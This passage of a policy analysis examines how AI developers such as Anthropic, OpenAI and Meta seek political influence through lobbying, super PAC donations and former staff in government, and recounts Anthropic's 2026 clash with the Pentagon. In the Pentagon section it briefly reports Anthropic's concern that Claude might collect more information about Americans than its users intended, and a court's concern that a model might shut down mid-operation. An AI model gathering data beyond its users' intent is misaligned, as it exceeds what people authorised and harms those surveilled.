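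These budgets do not follow the quality of the companies' models. Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025, its worst year in AI, than in any other year. Anthropic, which led the capability rankings for much of late 2026, spent less than an eighth as much as Meta in 2025. Meta's total also covers children's online safety, privacy and many other issues besides AI, but so do Google's and Microsoft's.

Companies declare what they spend each year on lobbying EU institutions to an EU register, in broad ranges. Corporate Europe Observatory added these up in October 2025 and found that the digital industry spent about €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta declared the most, at €10 million, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each declared about €7 million.

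### What the filings leave out

For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying. It listed seven lobbyists and contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House. The subjects included export controls, military procurement, energy for data centres, health care, a children's safety bill and the Census Bureau's budget. The filing gives a single sum for all of them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on frontier safety. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of the bills.

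The federal rules also leave out some kinds of spending. They don't cover lobbying of state governments, so the table excludes money spent on the fights over California's bills. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to register as lobbyists, so a chief executive can meet the president without registering. Companies can also hire advisers who don't contact officials themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that pays a large lobbying firm for help with its messaging. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fee isn't public.

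Even the totals for disclosed lobbying spending vary by source. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Google spent $3.57 million, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports $5.3 million for its parent company. Several parts of Google file separately, which probably explains the gap.

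European records have gaps too. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary joined Germany's lobby register on 12 April 2024, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Negotiators had settled the AI Act four months earlier, so the entry gives no evidence of what OpenAI told German officials while the law was being negotiated.

### Political funds

The largest sums have gone into elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. *What AI companies want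 for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $40 million in two gifts to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The second gift, of $20 million, arrived in late July 2026. That month, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a personal gift by Amodei. Anthropic's two gifts alone were more than five times what it had spent on federal lobbying since 2023.

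The two funds took opposite sides in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. By Earle's account, groups connected to Anthropic spent about $10 million helping Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future paid for attacks on him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Many things can decide a single primary, and the RAISE Act is still law. But legislators elsewhere will have noticed that the legislator who wrote a frontier safety law lost his next election despite $10 million in support. Leading the Future's backers could consider their money well spent whether or not it decided the race.

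### Money and access

Political scientists long found it hard to show that donations buy meetings, because donors give to politicians who would have met them anyway. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment, published in 2016. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The prospective attendees were all political donors, but the group revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. It told the others that the attendees were local constituents.

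In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, a member of Congress or a chief of staff met the visitors in eight of the 64 offices where staff knew about the donations (12.5%) and in three of the 127 where they did not (2.4%). That is a fivefold difference, but it rests on only 11 meetings. The visitors had no technical knowledge to offer and controlled no investment, so the experiment is good evidence that money by itself gets people access. Kalla and Broockman did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's position on the bill.

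This evidence suggests that a paused developer that kept giving to campaigns could expect to keep meeting senior people in Congress. Many others would be lobbying on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of all lobbyists in Washington, up from 11% in 2020.

Issue One thinks that technology companies have bought much more than meetings. Its main example is Mark Zuckerberg, who joined a White House advisory council on AI hours after juries in two states had found Meta negligent in cases about harm to children. Issue One also reports that the White House intervened so that he and Google's Sundar Pichai would not have to testify at a Senate hearing in July 2026. Avoiding a hearing is a real benefit, and it didn't depend on having the best model, since Meta did not have it. But both companies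 also have enormous investments in the United States, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from lobbying.

### The European and Californian laws

In 2022 OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves, according to documents obtained by *Time*. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments and wanted the heavier duties to fall on businesses that put a model to a risky use. The AI Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, as the companies had asked, but after the release of ChatGPT legislators added separate duties for the developers of such models.

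The strictest of those duties fell on the companies with the largest budgets, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were tiny, had governments on their side. If spending decided who bears such duties, the strictest would have fallen on the smaller companies.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm and made them answerable in court if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. Anthropic instead asked for amendments in July 2024. It wanted the state to penalise companies only after a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it opposed creating a new agency to supervise them. Legislators made many of these changes in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not ask him to sign it.

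Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. OpenAI, Google and Meta got the veto they had asked for, and the changes Anthropic had made to the bill never took effect. The companies with the largest budgets opposed the bill, but so did several Democratic members of Congress and a number of well-known AI researchers, and any of them could have persuaded Newsom. He said he objected because the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without regard to how risky their uses were.

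SB 53 followed a year later and required much less. It made companies publish their safety plans but did not create the liability they had fought over in 2024, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits. Technology trade associations opposed even this version. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as complying if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of this, since the law lets California accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

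Anthropic's *Policy* page lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's code of practice as measures the company has advocated, and all four are now in force or enacted. A company can build such a record by endorsing bills late, once they are likely to pass and no longer contain what it dislikes. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had criticised an earlier version of the RAISE Act. A better test of influence is whether a bill would have failed without the company's support, and Leicht doubts that SB 53 would have.

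### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies wanted the ban to avoid following dozens of different rules, and OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March. Issue One describes the provision as an attempt to cash in on years of lobbying, and counts $36 million in federal lobbying by eight companies in the first half of 2025. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

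Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, and Amodei criticised it in the *New York Times*. Anthropic spent $1.28 million on lobbying in the same six months, according to quarterly filings reproduced by Legilist. Its side won against several companies that spent more, but Anthropic does not deserve the credit. Forty state attorneys general of both parties had also objected, as had Republican governors. Many senators did not want to tell their own states what to do, and would probably have voted the same way without Anthropic.

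Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump sided with the companies in an executive order that mainly told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states that kept them. Issue One calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation and lists it among the industry's biggest wins, but that description is too strong, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois has passed a frontier law since.

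They have also kept lobbying in the states. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was warning that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. That same month, Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him on technology companies' long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite.

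### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest evidence of what Anthropic itself wants from Congress is a confidential bill it had been circulating there, which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

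Proving in court that a catastrophe is imminent is a much harder test for a government to meet than the safety standards Amodei had proposed in June, particularly if nobody can demonstrate the danger until it happens. Anthropic said it would rewrite the passage on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

One explanation is that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking for less than its chief executive does in public, as sceptics would expect. Another is that they wrote what they thought a Republican Congress might pass. The draft doesn't show which is right, but either way the company with the top-ranked model thought it had to ask for less than it said was needed. Congress has not passed the bill in any form, and so far the bill has mostly brought Anthropic criticism from its usual allies.

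### Why larger budgets often lose

These results are consistent with *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of the question, by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and their colleagues. They randomly chose 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change at all. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted, and the side defending existing policy usually won.

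They did not conclude that money is useless. Rich organisations tend to face other rich organisations, and most coalitions include both wealthy and poor members, so budgets partly cancel out. Existing policy also reflects victories that wealthy groups won long ago. A company that is happy with the current law can lobby successfully for decades to keep it, with no visible change in policy.

The economist Karam Kang studied energy bills in Congress and estimated in 2016 that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130%. With billions of dollars at stake, changing the odds by a fraction of a percentage point can be worth more than the lobbying costs.

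The AI cases fit this pattern fairly well. The moratorium and SB 1047 would both have changed the law, and both failed. The moratorium's supporters had far more money than its opponents, while most of the money in the SB 1047 fight was against the bill. SB 53 and the EU AI Act passed, but only after legislators removed or narrowed the provisions companies objected to most. Four cases are too few for statistics, and the companies were seldom all on one side.

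A big spender did get the change it wanted in export controls on AI chips. Anthropic wants strict controls, and Nvidia wants to sell its chips. Nvidia increased its federal lobbying almost eightfold in 2025, and the Trump administration approved sales of advanced chips to China. But Nvidia was also the most valuable company in the world, and the government needs its chips, which may also explain the approval. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in both of the first two quarters of 2026, but in that time the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the Commerce Department restricted two of its models. Companies often spend more because they are in trouble, which makes lobbying look less effective than it is.

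The finding about existing policy is discouraging for a paused developer. There is no general limit on training frontier models, so a company that wanted one would have to change policy, while its rivals would only have to block the change. A company without a leading model can still use money to get meetings, and perhaps to stop a bill. But none of these fights offers much evidence that money can get a strict new law passed when other companies are paying to oppose it.

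### How long a paused developer could pay

Lobbying is very cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. The $1.97 million it spent in the second quarter of 2026 is about 0.01% of the $17 billion in revenue that Pejic gives for the third quarter.

Suppose that a developer with that revenue paused and set aside $60 million a year for lobbying and political gifts together, which is more than Anthropic spent on both in the first seven months of 2026. Suppose also that customers left quickly, so that revenue halved every six months. With revenue starting at $68 billion a year, the political budget would take this share of it after *t* years:

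60 ÷ (68,000 × 0.5^(2*t*))

The share rises from 0.09% at the start to 1.4% after two years, 5.6% after three and 23% after four, a level no board would agree to.

The company would probably be in serious difficulty before then for other reasons. Anthropic has said it is investing $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and a developer with a commitment of that size would still owe much of it after its customers had left. Shareholders who had seen revenue fall by three-quarters in a year might also object to funding a campaign to restrict the industry, however small the cost. A developer could protect its political budget by giving the money to an independent nonprofit in advance. Ten years of the same budget would cost $600 million, less than 1% of one year's revenue before the pause.

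Rivals could afford to respond, though. Their revenue would be growing, partly from customers the paused company had lost, and Leading the Future raised more than $100 million in pledges when the industry was much smaller. Within two years, rivals could be spending enough to make a fund that looked large at the time of the pause relatively minor.

Meta, Google and Microsoft can pay their lobbyists from advertising and software revenue, whatever happens to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to their models. Their founders and staff fund many of the political donations, and their wealth is largely in shares whose value depends on the same sales. Because these two companies' money comes from having a leading model, it is not really an alternative to one. If either company paused development, it would lose its lead sooner than it ran out of money.

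## Developers' staff in government

A developer's former employees who work in government keep their jobs when the company stops training models. If some of the company's influence comes from knowing people in office, that influence might last longer in a pause than its lead or its revenue. People also move from government to developers, and critics call the movement in both directions the revolving door.

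| Person | At a developer | In government | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017–2021 | US institute, since April 2024 | Senior technical adviser at the institute; board member of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, 2021–2023 | UK institute; also the prime minister's AI adviser, August 2025 to September 2026 | Vice-chair of the UK institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind until December 2023 | UK institute, April 2024 to 2026 | Chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit |
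| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic from December 2024 | Chosen to lead the US institute in April 2026, replaced within days | Unclear |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Anthropic, since 2025 | Director of the US institute, February 2024 to February 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | OpenAI, since summer 2026 | White House science office, 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI |

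### From developers to the institutes

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. When the U.S. Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at its new institute, he had left OpenAI three years earlier and was running a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center.

Christiano has worked at the US institute under both Biden and Trump, and now also has a position at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit that controls it. But the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, says he sits on its own board and its safety and security committee, and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the institute,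 where he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited more heavily from developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. But according to the institute, its interim director came from GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, and its chair is a technology investor.

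Leung had worked on governance at OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She became the institute's chief technology officer, and from August 2025 she also reported directly to the prime minister, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She had left OpenAI two years earlier.

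Leung and Irving both gave up their full-time government jobs in 2026, for reasons unrelated to their former employers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances and says she will also advise the government's AI Taskforce. Irving left for family reasons and intended to stay on as an adviser. He is a cofounder of Resolution, which works on aligning AI systems more capable than people, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him. The founders' announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, says several of the institute's alignment researchers went with him, so the institute lost some of its expertise to an organisation that has no frontier model.

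### The Burns appointment

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the US institute. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a science administrator from Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on how this happened. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official said the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being taken on. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, wrote in an August letter to the commerce secretary that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

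The *Post*'s explanation is plausible because the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February. If it is right, the department picked Burns for his knowledge, but the White House rejected him because he had worked at Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported in July that Fall, who had no such history, also lasted only three months, so the job was insecure for other reasons too.

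Within about a week of Amodei's April meeting with senior officials about Claude Mythos, a former Anthropic researcher had lost the top job at the institute that tests such models. The timing is some evidence that having a leading model doesn't protect a company's contacts in government.

### From government to developers

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, oversaw its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left about two weeks after Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025) and later joined Anthropic. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her work there as making sure that AI benefits everyone, so her role does not appear to be lobbying.

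Kelly signed an agreement with Anthropic as an official and later went to work for the company. There is little sign that she favoured it, since OpenAI got the same kind of agreement at the same time. Hiring her also didn't give Anthropic much access to the new administration, because the officials she had worked with were mostly out of office. She was probably one of the three Biden officials whose hiring David Sacks held against the company.

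Dean Ball looked like a safer choice because he had served in the Trump administration. In *Biography*, he describes himself as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team at OpenAI, working on frontier policy and the company's internal governance.

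By mid-July, Ball was quarrelling publicly with people from the administration he had served. He had predicted that the administration would end up making Chinese models legally risky for companies to use. Sacks asked whether this was a plea for rules that would benefit OpenAI. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball replied that he had been forecasting the policy and did not think it was a good idea.

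White House officials also warned OpenAI that hiring Ball could damage its relationship with the administration, according to SmarterX's summary of a *New York Post* report. Three of them said he had exaggerated his part in the Action Plan. Ball has a reason to overstate his role, and the officials, who have fallen out with him, have a reason to understate it. Either way, OpenAI hired someone who knew how the White House worked and found that some officials there disliked him.

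Anthropic made a similar attempt on 13 February 2026, when it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026)). Two weeks later, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Liddell didn't prevent the order, though he may have helped to repair relations afterwards.

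### How a former employee could affect policy

One way former staff carry a developer's influence into government is through technical assumptions they seldom question. Irving gives an example in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about needed the access and scale that only a developer has. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink is one reason safety teams inside companies try a fairly narrow set of approaches.

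An official with such assumptions might favour frontier developers without any of them lobbying for it. This would not necessarily help a developer that paused, because someone who believes only work on the newest models counts will also discount evidence from a company that has stopped building them.

Personal trust can matter as much as shared assumptions. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's disputes with the government was partly due to negotiators disliking each other. A former colleague negotiating for the government might at least have known when a blunt message was not meant as a refusal.

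A company also needs to know which officials to contact. Irving writes that the UK institute has "lots of access to very senior government decision makers", and people who used to work with its staff can find out which of those decision makers is handling a question. He told 80,000 Hours that you could probably list fewer than ten people in the world who could slow AI down if they all agreed to. If the number is anywhere near that small, knowing them personally is very useful.

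Drafting skill gives the most direct influence, because many officials can say roughly what they want but few can write it in terms an engineer would accept. Within days of joining the institute, Irving was helping to word the Seoul commitments so that the technical details were right. Google, which owns his previous employer, was about to sign them. Irving did influence the text, but he was working for the British government, and nothing suggests that Google gained from his influence.

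People like Irving and Christiano have spent much of their careers on alignment and would probably give similar advice whoever had employed them. Their influence is therefore better evidence that governments respect alignment research than that they respect OpenAI or DeepMind. Irving gives the shortage of work on coordination as a reason for going into government in *Why I joined AISI*, and that is unlikely to be a company's agenda.

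An organisation can also have former staff in government without building models. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by a campaign group, lists former colleagues of Ball's from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that builds no models. One is now a senior adviser at the US institute and two are at the State Department, so the think tank is about as well represented as some frontier developers.

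### Capture and the rules against it

Critics of the revolving door worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. An official who hopes for a job at OpenAI may treat it leniently, and one who used to work there may own its shares or share its views. The Revolving Door Project discusses Ball's connections alongside the millions of dollars OpenAI spends on federal lobbying.

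American law deals with the more obvious conflicts:

- Officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances, or those of an organisation on whose board they sit. Christiano's seat on the Foundation's board would make it very hard for him to work on OpenAI matters without recusal.
- For a year after leaving a company, officials should normally stay out of cases in which it is a party, unless their agency authorises them to take part.
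- Former officials may never represent anyone before the government in a specific case, such as a contract, that they worked on substantially themselves.
- Senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after they leave.

An order by Biden required his appointees to promise to avoid their former employers' cases for two years, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In Britain, senior civil servants need approval for new jobs they take within two years of leaving, and the approval can come with a ban on lobbying.

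Most of these rules cover particular cases, such as one company's testing agreement. They do much less to limit a former employee who applies a company's way of thinking to a rule for the whole industry. They have also required Christiano, one of the best-qualified people in government to judge whether a model is dangerous, to give up evaluating models altogether.

Former employees do not always protect their old companies. Leung was still the UK institute's chief technology officer during the tests that went wrong in July 2026, and the institute disclosed the incident although it embarrassed OpenAI.

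### Whether contacts last

The best evidence comes from lobbyists who used to be congressional staff. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, compares these lobbyists' revenue before and after the legislator they had worked for left office, with lobbyists whose old bosses stayed as the control group. Those who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

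A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax or health care, so the lost quarter is a rough measure of what clients were paying for the connection. The other three-quarters must have come from something else, such as expertise, reputation or contacts with other people.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tried to separate the role of lobbyists' contacts from that of their expertise. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaigns. When a politician moved to a committee on a different subject, connected lobbyists tended to switch to that subject too, which they would be unlikely to do if they were selling only specialist knowledge. Bertrand and her colleagues also found a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listened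 to. Clients paid a more consistent premium for contacts than for expertise.

A lobbyist losing a senator is only partly comparable to a company losing its lead, because a developer that pauses still has its contacts in government. The 24% drop is therefore a better guide to how an election affects any developer than to how a pause does. For a paused developer, the useful finding is that contacts have value apart from current expertise, and they remain in place until the official leaves.

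The comparison has other weaknesses. Revenue reflects what clients thought a contact was worth, and they could have been wrong about its effect on policy. Staff at a testing institute also have less freedom than senators to do favours for old friends.

OpenAI may soon provide a small test. In January 2026 it hired Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as its vice president of global policy (Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026)). After Newsom leaves office in January 2027, O'Leary will still know how the state government works, but her connection to him will be much less useful, however good OpenAI's models are.

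### What a pause would change

Former employees would keep their government posts if their old company paused, but they would gradually leave for other reasons. Suppose ten of them hold relevant government jobs, a third of those remaining leave each year, and nobody from the company replaces them. About seven would be left after one year, four after two, and three after three. The departure rate is invented, but it isn't far from what happened to Christiano, Leung and Irving. About two and a half years after Irving started, one of the three had left and another had given up her full-time jobs.

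Even at that rate, the contacts would probably last at least a year longer than the company's models remained scarce. A developer that paused could reasonably expect someone at an institute to take its calls for two or three years.

Those people would be harder to replace, because the developer's researchers would gradually lose touch with current models. Time away from a frontier developer need not rule someone out for a government job. The US institute hired Christiano three years after he left OpenAI, although his nonprofit had tested GPT-4 before its release in the meantime. A pause might even send more people into government at first, if researchers with less to do at the company looked for other ways to work on safety. Those who wanted to train frontier models would presumably go to rivals, and any who later entered government would be contacts for those rivals instead.

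Hiring former officials would also be harder. Ball told Axios that he chose OpenAI because it had invented many of the key breakthroughs of recent years, and he praised its energy. Someone with those motives would be less drawn to a company that had left the frontier, although others might join because it had left.

A change of government can remove contacts much faster than a pause would. Kelly left within weeks of a new president taking office. People also leave during a president's term. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks had left his White House job earlier that year and that Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, planned to leave by the end of June. If a developer paused in December 2026, a new administration would replace most of its remaining contacts just over two years later.

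Britain changed prime ministers in July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer. Three months later Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). But not every contact lost value. Any company that had got to know Kanishka Narayan in his junior post under Starmer, which covered the institute, was much better connected once he became the country's first cabinet-level AI minister (Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026)).

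Technical staff seem more likely than political appointees to keep their jobs through these changes, as Christiano's service under two presidents suggests. A developer planning a pause would therefore do better to have its former researchers in the institutes than its former lobbyists in the White House. It could still face the kind of objection that apparently led to Burns losing his job. A company that stopped training and campaigned for limits on everyone else would be politically conspicuous, and an administration that opposed those limits might not want the company's former employees in charge of testing.

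## What happened when leading developers clashed with governments in 2026

Anthropic's models stayed at or near the top throughout 2026, but its relations with the US government kept changing. In little more than nine months, the government banned the company's products, sought its help, forced its best models offline, had it sign a safety accord, and consulted it on how to announce a weakness in the internet's cryptography. Anthropic's rank can't explain those swings, because it hardly changed. The case can therefore show whether leading is enough to give a developer access or influence, but the evidence on what a developer keeps after it stops leading comes from companies that fell behind.

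### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had unusually good access to the American military. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

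In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and from December Amodei and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei's case was partly technical. Anthropic believed from its training and testing that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions and might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. In Bouwen's theory, officials trade access for this kind of knowledge.

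On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened, he might designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could spy on or sabotage the military, and cut it off from government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

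Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth then made the designation under two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in a first decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.
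- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war to spare one company a financial loss.
- On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the designation before her and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.
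- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges disagreed about whether Anthropic's restrictions made it dangerous. Lin noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The only remaining objection was "trust", which in practice meant that the company had criticised the Pentagon in the press. She also pointed out that nobody compels a suspected saboteur to supply the military, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)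 reports that the appeals court's majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that a heavily restricted model would shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

Anthropic had excellent access until the last day, negotiating its contract in person with a cabinet secretary, which few companies get to do. But it had almost no influence on the policy. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow any lawful use, and that order stood. His remark about other vendors suggests that this was because an official with several capable suppliers loses little by dropping one, however good its model is.

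The government didn't get what it wanted either, since Anthropic kept its restrictions. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement. The ban on contractors did much more damage because it affected the company's ordinary business, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting its refusal, as did four technology trade associations.

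The refusal was a sacrifice that signaled Anthropic's sincerity, much as a pause would. Hegseth seems to have believed that the company meant what it said, but this didn't persuade him. Trump accused it of trying to strong-arm the military. Officials can believe a company is sincere and still treat it as disobedient, which is a risk for any developer that hopes a sacrifice will persuade them.

### The disclosure of Claude Mythos

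In April, the appeals court refused to lift the designation, and Anthropic disclosed the long-hidden security flaws that Claude Mythos had found. By 17 April, Amodei was back in talks with senior administration officials, who wanted access to the model.

The talks continued for months. When Lin ruled in late August, the government was still discussing with Anthropic the use of Mythos in what she called "an array of sensitive contexts", while its lawyers argued that it couldn't trust the company. The Pentagon never withdrew its designation, and Hegseth celebrated the September ruling by posting that Anthropic was a confirmed supply-chain risk. Anthropic regained access to the parts of the government that wanted Mythos, but its dispute with the Pentagon, which had started the conflict, remained unresolved.

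The disclosure probably influenced policy, because it alarmed officials enough to start work on an order about testing frontier models. Anthropic had much less say over what the order contained. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model, and that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser. Trump himself said he delayed because he disliked the text and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days and left it voluntary.

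One company's finding put a subject on the agenda, and people who wanted weaker rules then shaped the response, which is close to what Hacker and Pierson would expect. In an essay that Axios covered on 10 June, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory.

### The June export controls

In the same essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Two days after the Axios report, the Commerce Department showed that a government can act quickly when it doesn't need a legislature.

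On 12 June the department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national. The directive covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, Americans included (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

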